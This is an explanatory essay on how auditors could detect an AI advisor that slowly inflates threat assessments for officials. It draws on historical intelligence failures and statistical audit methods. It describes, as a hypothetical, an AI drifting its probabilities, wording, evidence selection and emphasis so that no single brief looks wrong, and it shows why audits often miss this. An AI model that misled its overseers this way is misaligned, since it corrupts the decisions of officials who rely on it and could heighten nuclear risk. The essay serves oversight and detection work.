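# Detecting slow threat inflation in an AI advisor's assessments

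## What is slow threat inflation by an AI advisor, and why would it be hard to see?

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Scholars have studied it mostly in politicians and security agencies. An AI advisor is an AI system that writes or drafts assessments of foreign threats for officials. It could inflate threats so gradually that no single report looks wrong.

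In an invented example, an AI advisor writes a weekly brief on one nuclear-armed rival. The first brief reports a missile exercise, calls it routine and puts the chance of a nuclear alert within the year at 5 percent. Some months later, the advisor describes a similar exercise as larger than some recent ones, which is true. By the end of the first year, it is adding, also truthfully, that exercises can serve as cover for real preparations. After two years, it opens the brief with the exercise, describes the rival as building options for a surprise attack, and puts the chance of an alert at 30 percent. Yet the rival has held about as many exercises as before, satellite photographs show the same missiles in the same places, and no new source has spoken of an attack. Spread over 104 briefs, the rise from 5 to 30 percent averages about a quarter of a percentage point a week, too small a change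 for an editor to send any one brief back.

Slow threat inflation is a gradual rise in the level of threat an AI advisor reports, beyond what changes in the evidence justify. The definition has to mention evidence because rivals do sometimes become more dangerous, and an honest advisor would then report a higher threat too.

An upward drift in an advisor's threat assessments is a campaign if a persistent aim drives it. The aim might be the advisor's own, or one that a developer, an official or a foreign intruder gave it. A drift can also be accidental. The vendor might update the model, or a manager who has just missed a warning might tell the advisor to flag more threats. The advisor might also use its own earlier briefs as background, so that last month's worry becomes this month's starting point. All of these could produce the same rise in assessed threat levels. An auditor would see that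 rise first and find it harder to tell whether anyone or anything intended it. Nobody has documented a case of an AI advisor running such a campaign, so the evidence on whether audits could catch one comes chiefly from past distortions of intelligence, audits of human analysts, statistics and experiments on language models.

### Four ways to inflate a threat

The most obvious way to inflate a threat is to raise its estimated probability, as the advisor in the example does. An auditor can compare these estimates over time.

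Threat inflation is harder to trace when the advisor strengthens its wording instead of raising its estimates. The advisor can keep the stated chance of an attack at 5 percent for two years while it starts calling an exercise a "rehearsal" and describing a rival that "could attack" as "positioned to attack." A busy reader will probably remember the wording better than the figure.

An advisor can also inflate a threat through selective evidence, giving only true facts but leaving out the reassuring ones. *Alarums and Excursions*, a Cato Institute chapter on why American leaders exaggerate dangers, points out that inflation need not involve lying. It gives the example of a beginner skiing the gentle slopes of New Hampshire who is warned about avalanches with accurate stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Nobody tells the beginner how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

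Finally, the advisor can mention the danger more often. For example, it might discuss a possible nuclear alert in one brief out of ten during the first year and in nine out of ten during the second, using the same sober paragraph each time. The distortion would be in how often the alert comes up, so no individual brief would show it.

An advisor could use a little of each, so an auditor who tracked only the probabilities might find nothing.

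*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004), a study of the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, offers a way to tell inflation from ordinary caution. Its first test is whether a claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible. An estimate that drifts slowly can pass that test for a long time. The 30 percent figure in the example might well fail it, but by then readers will have become used to an estimate of 29 percent.

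Kaufmann's other tests suit a drift better, because most of them need more than one document. An auditor can look for worst-case readings across largely unrelated questions, a pattern that disinterested analysis would be unlikely to produce. An auditor can also check whether alarming reports get less scrutiny than reassuring ones. Kaufmann also tests for circular logic, as when the Bush administration treated Saddam Hussein's supposed hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his hostility. A careful editor might catch this in a single paper, but over two years the reasoning can be spread across many briefs. In March the advisor might read an exercise as preparation because the rival is hostile, and in November call the rival hostile because it has been preparing.

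None of this clearly separates inflation from prudence. According to the Cato Institute chapter, the two are hard to tell apart when the speaker's job is to warn. An AI advisor has that job, and one that never raised a false alarm would almost certainly be missing real threats.

### How leaders get their picture of a threat

In *AI and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which leaders rely on others to observe the world and interpret what they find. A president cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missile bases, so collectors recruit agents, intercept messages and photograph the bases from space. Analysts then weigh the reports against each other, consider rival explanations, and write a judgment, often with a probability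 or level of confidence. Editors and other agencies comment on the draft. In the United States, the result may go into the President's Daily Brief or a longer assessment from the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of the different agencies.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished intelligence document usually leaves out the explanations the analyst considered and the doubts about each source. So an official reading brief 60 cannot easily tell whether the satellites detected something new or the author has changed. Comparing it with brief 59 is little help, because the two look much the same. Few people outside government can check the assessment either, since hardly any of them can afford the means to watch foreign missiles.

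Reviewers at other agencies might object to a slant in an assessment, but in the United States such review has lately declined. According to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, two US officials said that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which reduced the number of joint reports. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency participates fully. Former and current officials also described analysts who avoid writing anything at odds with the White House's views. An AI advisor that learned from those analysts' work or corrections could pick up the same habit without anyone planning it.

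### What an audit of outputs measures

In an audit of outputs, the auditor collects the advisor's dated briefs over months or years, along with any surviving evidence the advisor had at the time, and looks for patterns that no single brief would reveal. The auditor doesn't need access to the inside of the model. The first step is often to give each brief a threat score, a number for how dangerous the brief makes the situation sound. The brief's author may supply the score, as with the 5 and the 30 percent above, or a rater may assign it after reading the text.

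Suppose that each week the advisor estimates the chance of a clash on the rival's border that week. Past records show clashes in about 10 weeks out of 100, so the base rate, or how often this kind of event happens in general, is about 10 percent. The advisor says 20 percent each week for 100 weeks. If its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen, clashes should occur in about 20 of those weeks.

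The count will vary by chance, so the auditor needs a rule, such as reporting inflation if clashes occur in 13 weeks or fewer. If the true chance of a clash was 20 percent, the auditor would still accuse an honest advisor about 5 percent of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. If the true chance was only 10 percent, the auditor would catch the inflation about 88 percent of the time, which is the audit's power.

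The result is less encouraging if the advisor says 13 percent when the true probability is 10 percent. To keep the false-alarm rate under 5 percent, the auditor can then flag inflation only if the count is 7 or fewer, which reduces the power to about 21 percent. Even with two years of weekly forecasts, the auditor would miss the inflation about four times out of five. This calculation also treats the weeks as independent, but real clashes come in clusters, which would weaken the audit further. Nuclear crises are rarer than border clashes, so inflated forecasts of them would be even harder to detect.

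### How far AI has entered this work

Intelligence produced by machines already reaches senior readers. In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said that his agency was circulating products that no human hands had touched. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes the label on these products, which shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both. An auditor could use the label to decide which documents to collect, but not to judge whether they overstate threats.

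On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no person was involved in the writing, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* also called the report fully autonomous. None of the coverage gives the report's subject, so it may have been routine.

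Ellis's plans matter more for the long run. The CIA intends to build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. Ellis said these would not do analysts' thinking for them but would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards for good analysis, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Key judgments are the part of an assessment that leaders are most likely to read, so an assistant that drafts them influences the wording even when an analyst signs the page. Checking each draft against the standards is sensible, but a slow drift would pass that check.

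Later announcements point the same way. In June 2026, CIA director Ratcliffe spoke of taking "smart risks" with AI and correcting course along the way, though he also insisted that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). A presidential memo had told the security agencies to adopt AI quickly from a range of suppliers, but it did not directly settle how much human involvement the tools require (Insurance Journal, 2026). By September, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted AI to help its analysts sift their data. Its cybersecurity chief expected jobs that take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

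The rules for checking such work lag behind. In 2026 The Cipher Brief listed questions that CIA analysts were still working through: how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to tell a machine's synthesis from a person's judgment, and what standards finished intelligence should meet when a machine wrote part of it. The same article anticipates ambassadors and commanders querying an AI system for a constantly updated picture of a threat. This should worry an auditor, because weekly briefs leave a dated series, while separate conversations leave one only if somebody keeps the logs. But software can record the alternatives it considered and the sources it used far more fully than a human analyst has time to, so an agency that kept those records could audit an AI advisor more closely than it has ever audited its people.

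### Could inflated warnings bring nuclear use closer?

A drift in threat assessments can do harm even if nobody launches an attack. A government that believes the risk of surprise attack is growing may disperse its missiles, keep more bombers ready, or allow less time to check a warning before it responds. The rival sees these moves and makes its own. Those enter the next brief as real evidence, so part of the alarm is now justified and the original drift is harder to find. The nearest precedent is VRYAN, a computer model that Soviet intelligence used in the 1980s to gauge the risk of an American surprise attack.

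Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries mostly about AI in the intelligence and planning work around the nuclear command system, where it could shape the assessments behind a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into the command system. He asked for explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear planning.

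Sceptics reply that politicians will not give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticises studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. It argues that these simulations put AI in a position no government will give it. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. In China, one man holds that authority and has no reason to share it. A survey of more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's AI-related requests for proposals found none for nuclear decisions. The commentary also argues that leaders are too confident in themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment.

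This argument is persuasive about launch decisions but weaker against a slow drift, which would affect the information leaders use to form their judgment without requiring them to overrule it. AI Frontiers itself lists misperception among the ways AI could make people more likely to go to war. It cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, supposed Soviet leads that turned out not to exist but still contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

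A better objection, drawn from the literature on threat inflation, is that an advisor's slant may change little if leaders use intelligence to support policies they already prefer. The Cato Institute chapter argues that estimates of danger mostly serve this purpose, and that alarmism, though common, rarely works. Iraq fits this account. Kaufmann blames top officials, who knew what policy they wanted and picked assessments to match, and he notes that an official estimate of October 2002 had judged Saddam Hussein unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked with weapons of mass destruction. An advisor's slant could still give officials who want a confrontation better material than they would otherwise have had, and it would probably matter most where leaders were undecided and had few other sources on the rival.

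## Has threat reporting drifted toward alarm before?

Governments have overstated foreign dangers for years at a time without AI. American analysts overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s and Iraq's weapons before 2003. The closest parallel to an AI advisor is VRYAN, a computer model used by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. American analysts underestimated the Soviet fear of an attack, dismissing it as propaganda.

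### A computer model of Soviet weakness

The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The report stayed secret until 2015, and censors removed many details about its sources.

The KGB developed the model in the 1970s and told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer compare Soviet and American strength without such a model. The model went into service in 1979, and its name came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack." It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning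 committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves.

The program reduced all this to one number, Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The experts considered the USSR safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They treated 40 as critical. Below that, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security, and a partly censored passage mentions a Soviet attack within weeks. By 1984 the model put the USSR at 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

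An auditor who checked the KGB's score of 45 against the data might have found nothing wrong with it. The Soviet economy really was falling behind, and the board also cites American simulations in which, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. The alarm came from a premise the KGB's analysts had adopted beforehand, that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. Under that premise, every disappointing economic figure counted as evidence of a coming war. To find the error, an auditor would have had to question what the score meant as well as how the KGB had calculated it.

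Nobody knows how much the number influenced the Politburo. The board found no sign that Soviet leaders had tied the model to military plans, but it suspected that they took the model seriously, partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. American analysts wrote in 1988 that the model's results might have added to the urgency at KGB headquarters. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes a KGB computer estimate from early 1981 that concluded the USSR was losing the Cold War. Fischer likens it to a long-range forecast that the Politburo treated as a hurricane warning, which would mean that much of the alarm came from the leaders themselves.

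### Officers who reported alarm they did not feel

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, announced a worldwide effort to detect American preparations for a nuclear strike. Historians usually call it RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack," but the advisory board uses the name VRYAN for both the model and the collection effort. KGB officers abroad had to watch military bases and government offices, as well as blood banks, slaughterhouses, the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of rare paintings.

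By the middle of the decade the KGB's catalogue held 292 warning signs. According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence files with commentary, the KGB and its East German partners do not appear to have ranked the signs or given them numerical weights. The files don't show how many signs the KGB would have taken to mean that an attack was coming.

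From February 1983, KGB stations in London and other NATO capitals had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent alarming material anyway because Moscow kept demanding it. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that officers were "required to report alarming information" even when they doubted it.

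The board reports that in March 1984 the KGB's London station took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance," a format it had not used for more than three years. That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. KGB officers usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have taken a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow singled out this report as especially interesting.

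The blood drive was real, but British towns hold blood drives in peacetime too, so one more would have been significant only if the number had risen well above normal. The officers rarely gave that kind of context. Their reports seemed to confirm headquarters' fears, and headquarters then asked for more. Fischer cites a former KGB officer in Washington who said that the Politburo's daily briefing books used information from RYaN.

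The fear eventually faded, and the board thinks this was probably mainly because the attack Moscow had expected for more than two years never came. Several of the most suspicious leaders had also died or lost their posts. In January 1985 an officer visiting from London tried to discuss the subject with a senior colleague in Moscow, who replied with an expletive.

Fischer, in his commentary on the East German files, disputes that RYaN wound down in 1984, since the KGB set up a new 300-post division for it that summer. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* says that regular reports continued until 1991. The last KGB chairman called the programme "window dressing" that produced regular assurances that no country planned a nuclear attack in the next few days. The two accounts are compatible if the bureaucracy kept running after the fear had faded. An auditor who counted reports would then have badly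 misjudged how worried anyone was.

Outsiders learned about the cycle from Gordievsky, a defector who escaped from Moscow in July 1985, four years after Andropov's announcement. The Americans received his full account that October but did not get important information on the computer model until the spring of 1987.

### The Americans who explained the alarm away

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. The board found that the Soviet air force suspended nearly all flights for several days, probably to keep its aircraft available for combat, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. According to the Wilson Center, the historian Simon Miles disputes part of this, arguing that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise.

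US intelligence agencies first examined the Soviet fear of war in a national estimate in May 1984. They wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that the talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad. They repeated this judgment almost word for word in August.

These analysts were doing something close to an audit of another government's alarm. They correctly noticed that it had risen, but concluded that it was a deliberate campaign. The board believes that conclusion was wrong.

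The analysts went wrong partly because they took the evidence one piece at a time. The May estimate stated that "each Soviet action has its own military or political purpose sufficient to explain it." Several intelligence officers told the board that the estimate was meant to explain a short run of odd events, and that nobody had used it to examine the reporting accumulated over several years. The August estimate explained some new command posts as part of a one-time exercise, but the posts kept operating long after the exercise ended.

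A small warning staff looked at a longer period and reached a different view. In June 1984 CIA director William Casey sent its list of warning signs to President Reagan and advised him to separate bluster from actions that required some sacrifice by the Soviets. For example, the Soviet army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, and factories had switched from tractors to tanks. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters could have done so without such sacrifices. Reagan found the list "really scary," but the agencies did not change their official position.

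In February 1990, almost six years after the first estimate, the board concluded that the president had received assessments that understated the danger. Analysts had accepted in 1988 that the fear had been real, but they put this in a restricted annex that few policymakers saw.

That verdict isn't final either. The board itself called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. Schaefer and colleagues report that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a Politburo meeting in May 1983 that he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. In 1981 Andropov had privately told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Perhaps the top leaders were less frightened than their orders suggested. Even so, the American analysts were overconfident. They stated a firm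 conclusion about the Soviet leadership's mindset in their opening judgments, but admitted only deep in the text that they had too little information about it.

For questions this grave, the board wanted analysts to set out each major explanation and rate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Under this system, analysts in 1984 could reasonably have called a genuine Soviet fear unlikely, but they would still have had to point out that provocative exercises would be very dangerous if the fear was real.

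This complicates an audit for threat inflation. A brief that gives several paragraphs to an unlikely danger may look inflated, but if it also states the low probability, the advisor is doing what the board recommended. An auditor who simply rewarded calmer assessments would also have rated the 1984 estimates highly.

### Bombers and missiles that nobody had built

In the 1950s the United States had few sources inside the Soviet Union, and its analysts relied heavily on what the Soviets chose to display. The bomber gap began with a 1955 air show where, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, analysts could assume a total of up to 40, and their forecasts of future production rose quickly.

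The missile gap followed. Estimates from 1954 to early 1957 expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In the second half of 1957, the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Analysts then changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959 and predicted a rapid build-up. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* gives both the forecasts and the forces the Soviets eventually had.

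| Date of forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| December 1960, Air Force only | Up to 1,200 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |

Garthoff blames a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts considered the habit prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while they thought an overestimate would lead only to some unnecessary precautions. The habit also affected how they read ambiguous evidence. When the Soviets stopped testing intercontinental missiles for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical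 problems.

These estimates stated their uncertainty openly. The March 1956 estimate warned that its evidence was incomplete and that it relied partly on guesses about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. It also mentioned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead of bombers, which is what happened. An auditor who checked only for proper caveats would have passed it.

New intelligence exposed both errors. By 1958, about three years after the air show, photographs from U-2 spy planes and closer study of Soviet factories had lowered the bomber forecasts. Howard Stoertz, who joined the estimates staff in 1956, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that the expected bombers were not appearing in military units and did not seem to be leaving the factories. Belief in the missile gap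 lasted about four years, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful of launchers.

Garthoff describes an even longer-running pattern that an auditor could have spotted without photographs. From 1946 to 1952, analysts repeatedly prepared worst-case estimates of a Soviet attack, usually set a year and a half to two years ahead, and postponed the date as it approached.

### The daily briefs on Iraq

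The American daily briefs on Iraq before the 2003 invasion most closely resemble the weekly briefs an AI advisor might write. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, to find out why the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been so wrong. In its March 2005 letter to him, the commission wrote that the daily briefs had overstated the case through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data."

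In the body of its report, the commission compares the President's Daily Brief, and a version with a wider readership, with the formal intelligence estimate on Iraq. It found the daily reports "if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced." The White House (2005) later quoted this passage to argue that Congress had seen much the same intelligence as the president. The commission did say that the underlying intelligence was not markedly different. In the fuller text kept by The American Presidency Project, the commission complains that the headlines and the "drumbeat of repetition" suggested many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

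The WMD Commission reported that the daily briefs often gave no indication of how uncertain their judgments were, and that some used information from a source already known to be a fabricator. The commission saw only a limited cross-section of the briefs, so it had little basis for saying whether those on Iraq were more alarmist than those on other countries.

The error came to light after the invasion, when search teams found no stockpiles of the suspected weapons. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* notes that the Senate intelligence committee had reported a major failure in July 2004, more than a year after the war began. The WMD commission's report followed eight months later.

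The commission's work is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit an AI advisor, because it found that headlines and repetition distorted the reports more than differences in their content did. A reader can count headlines and repeated claims without knowing whether the weapons exist. But the commission already knew whether they existed when it started reading. An auditor in 2002 would have had to decide whether the repetition was a distortion or a reasonable response to a growing danger.

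### What the cases share, and where an AI advisor differs

Much of the evidence in these cases was true. The blood drive took place, the ten bombers flew and Sputnik went into orbit. The errors came from assumptions about what people could not see. Some people, including the KGB officers in London and the American warning staff, had doubts at the time but could not change the official view.

Most corrections came from information outside the reports, and they usually took years. There may also be errors that nobody found. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a rival has but not what it plans to do, so an inflated judgment about a rival's intentions could go uncorrected for much longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

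None of these cases is a clear example of slow drift. Andropov started RYaN with an order, and the missile forecasts jumped within months of Sputnik. The Iraq briefs come closest, because their effect built up through repetition. The cases show that inflated warnings can persist for years even when experts read them, but they provide less evidence about how hard a gradual rise would be to detect.

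The officers in London sent what Moscow praised, and an AI advisor trained on its readers' ratings could learn to do the same, even though it would have no career to protect. In the 1950s, Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower missile numbers than the Air Force, so a careful reader could see that the experts disagreed. If every agency used the same AI model, some of that disagreement might disappear, and the agencies might all make the same mistake.

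The biggest difference may be how new evidence reaches leaders. Photographs ended belief in the bomber and missile gaps because people who doubted the estimates could look at the pictures. An agency that used the same AI system to interpret its satellite images and write its threat assessments would weaken that check, since a slant in the system could affect both.

An auditor can give an AI advisor last year's evidence again and see whether it now reaches a more alarming conclusion, provided the agency has kept the evidence and can hide the advisor's earlier answer from it. Nobody could have run that test on the KGB's officers in London, because they would have remembered what they wrote and what Moscow thought of it.

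## What did auditors find when they searched real intelligence reports for a slant?

The WMD Commission read the Iraq briefs after the invasion, when it already knew which claims were false. In September 2015 the Pentagon's inspector general began the harder task of searching for a slant in daily intelligence about a war still under way, the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIL). The reports came from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The alleged slant was toward good news, but an auditor looking for inflated threats would face the same problem.

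The complete findings are in a secret report of more than 500 pages. The statistics also appear in a shorter public version, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017). More than 30 people worked on the case and interviewed 120 witnesses. In his testimony to Congress as acting inspector general, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2017), Fine called the investigation one of the most extensive in his office's history.

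### A complaint about hundreds of small changes

In May 2015 an analyst at Central Command complained that his superiors had imposed a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and ISIL was struggling. He said they had done this through daily changes, some of them small, that added up over time. When the inspectors asked for samples, he had none, and said the pattern was there "collectively, over hundreds of products." A second analyst made a similar complaint and admitted that it was hard to prove. As an example, he said editors changed "retreat" to "relocated" when it described Iraqi forces.

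The inspectors found edits of this sort, such as "flee" changed to "leave" and "slow progress" changed to "deliberate progress." One draft said Iraqi forces had lost control of a city, while the final text said they had ceded its badly damaged centre and repositioned troops nearby. The command's intelligence leaders denied any slant, and several witnesses said the leaders simply wanted military terms in place of emotional ones. Some of the supposedly banned words also appeared in finished reports.

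Any one of these edits could have an innocent explanation, and a few examples remembered by suspicious people can't show which way the edits leaned overall. So the inspectors drew a random sample.

### How the inspectors compared drafts with final texts

Between May 2014 and September 2015, Central Command issued 1,301 reports of the four kinds named in the complaints: 428 intelligence summaries, 412 briefing slides called First Looks, 423 daily updates for the commander and 38 editions of an ISIL assessment tool. The inspectors chose a stratified random sample of 140, drawing from each kind separately so that the rarest would not be left out. They took 20 of the 38 editions of the assessment tool and about one in ten of the other reports.

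They then searched shared drives and emails and found 3,442 draft versions, about 25 for each report. They identified first drafts of 137 of the 140 reports to compare with the final versions.

The inspectors rated each of the two versions as positive, neutral or negative about ISIL, and separately about the Iraqi forces, and noted any change in the rating. They also counted every edit relating to either side, except for grammar, formatting and simple clarifications, and judged whether it made that side look stronger or weaker. A senior investigator checked all the counts and disagreed with the first result on 23 of the 137 reports, or about one in six, so even trained readers with both texts in front of them sometimes differed about tone.

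### What the edits added up to

The inspectors found no edits to count in 70 of the 137 reports. The other 67 contained 223 edits, and 60 of these, spread over 32 reports, affected the tone. In the table below, good news means ISIL looks weaker or the Iraqi forces look stronger. The last column is a simple check that the inspectors did not report.

| Comparison | Toward good news | Toward bad news | Significant, according to the inspectors? | Sign test p-value |
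|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits about ISIL | 30 | 15 | No | 0.04 |
| Edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 | No | 1.00 |
| Whole-report tone on ISIL | 5 | 9 | Yes | 0.42 |
| Whole-report tone on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 | No | 0.79 |

The inspectors used a 90 percent confidence level, which means a 10 percent false-alarm rate. At that level, the 9-to-5 split in overall tone was statistically significant, but the two-to-one split in edits about ISIL was not. The split in tone went against the complaint, because more reports ended up making ISIL look stronger. Fine called the results "mixed."

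The sign test in the last column treats each edit as a coin toss. If the editors had no lean, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, would happen about 3.6 percent of the time, which is rare enough to easily meet the inspectors' standard. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would happen about 42 percent of the time, so it is not evidence of a lean. The sign test therefore reverses both of the inspectors' verdicts on ISIL.

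The most likely reason is that the edits are not independent. An editor who decides that a draft exaggerates ISIL's strength might soften five sentences in it, and those five edits would reflect a single decision. The 45 edits about ISIL came from at most 32 reports. If they reflected only 27 independent decisions, split 18 to 9, the p-value would rise to 0.12 and the result would no longer be significant at the 90 percent level.

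Each intelligence summary in the sample stood for about ten published ones, but each assessment tool stood for only about two. If much of the softening was in the assessment tools, its share would shrink when the inspectors projected the results onto all 1,301 reports.

The inspectors' figures suggest that something like this happened. From June to September 2015, 12 edits made ISIL look weaker and 3 made it look stronger, but the inspectors calculated that this difference would be significant only if they lowered their confidence level to 50 percent. A less lopsided split of 10 to 4, from October 2014 to January 2015, would have been significant at 87 percent. This could be explained if most of the 12 edits came from a few heavily edited reports, or from reports of the rare kind. The public report doesn't list the edits by individual report, so outsiders can't check.

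The inspectors also made more than 20 such comparisons across the periods. With a 10 percent risk of error in each, about two could look significant by chance, and the 9-to-5 result may be one of them.

These results neither prove nor refute the complaint. In this sample, the edits about ISIL leaned toward good news, though perhaps by chance. The edits about the Iraqi forces didn't lean either way, which counts against the complaint, because the edits were allegedly meant to flatter those forces as well.

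A larger sample could have revealed a smaller lean. With 45 independent edits, an auditor using the inspectors' standard has a four-in-five chance of noticing a lean only if about 70 percent of all edits go the same way. Reading all 1,301 reports would have produced roughly 420 edits about ISIL, enough to give the same chance of noticing a lean of about 56 or 57 percent. Clustering among the edits would raise both percentages. The inspectors would also have had to find and sort some 30,000 drafts. A language model could do much of that reading, but the auditor would then have to check the model's ratings for slant.

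### Slants that this method could not see

The inspectors excluded whole paragraphs and slides added after the first draft, because they could not tell whether these contained new intelligence or a new view of old intelligence. This was reasonable, but it means they would have missed an editor who left a pessimistic draft unchanged and added an optimistic paragraph at the top, however many reports they examined.

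The inspectors also had strict rules for judging tone. New wording generally counted only if it described a different outcome, such as more casualties or less territory, and moving troops did not count if a force kept its overall strength. The change from "retreat" to "relocated," the second analyst's own example, could easily have been among the 163 edits that the inspectors judged to have no effect on tone. They rated whole reports on only three levels, so a report could become much rosier and still be "neutral." An auditor looking for slow drift would need a much finer scale.

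Self-censorship is a more serious problem. The inspectors concluded that some analysts had stopped submitting assessments they expected to clash with their leaders' views. One division leader said that after enough scoldings from a three-star general, you start looking for a less inflammatory way to put the facts. Once analysts do that, the first draft is already mild and the editor has nothing to change. Comparing drafts with edited reports therefore reveals less of the slant the more thoroughly analysts censor themselves.

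Some bad news may never have reached a draft. Major General Steven Grove, the intelligence director, often wanted to let a report from a single source "bake" until others confirmed it. Sometimes the confirmation came so late that the news was stale and nobody published it. Many analysts believed that bad news had to meet a higher standard of proof than good news, but the leaders denied this. If the analysts were right, the slant lay partly in what the reports omitted, and comparing drafts would not reveal that part.

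The sample also had almost no baseline. It began in May 2014, the month the new deputy intelligence director arrived. Only 17 reports date from that month, before Grove took over in June, and the inspectors counted no edits in them that affected tone. That is too few reports to tell whether editors at Central Command had always toned down drafts about the enemy. The first complainant said the close editing started in October 2014. From then on, 29 edits about ISIL shifted the tone toward good news and 13 shifted it toward bad news, but the sample has only three such edits from the months before, too few for a comparison.

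Finally, the inspectors could identify the editor or the level of review for only 9 of the 32 reports with tone edits, and the reason for only one. In that case, the deputy director had removed a line about Iraqi forces controlling a city and noted that the information was out of date. The edit made the Iraqi forces look weaker, the opposite of what one would expect if the complaint were right.

The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the leaders had not distorted intelligence systematically or intentionally and had committed no misconduct. The finding on intent had to rest mainly on interviews, emails and the inspectors' study of particular disputes, because the edits showed little about motive. At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Inspector General Report Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM* (2017), the chairwoman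 asked Fine which side had carried the burden of proof, and he said his office had not applied one. This matters because the evidence was thin, and failing to find distortion is a weaker result than showing there was none.

### Analysts who saw a slant, and readers who compared

In a 2015 survey by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 45 of 119 respondents at Central Command, or 38 percent, said someone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis in the face of persuasive evidence. Excluding those who answered "not applicable," the figure was 41 percent, compared with 23 percent for the combatant commands as a group. Central Command's figure fell to 22 percent a year later.

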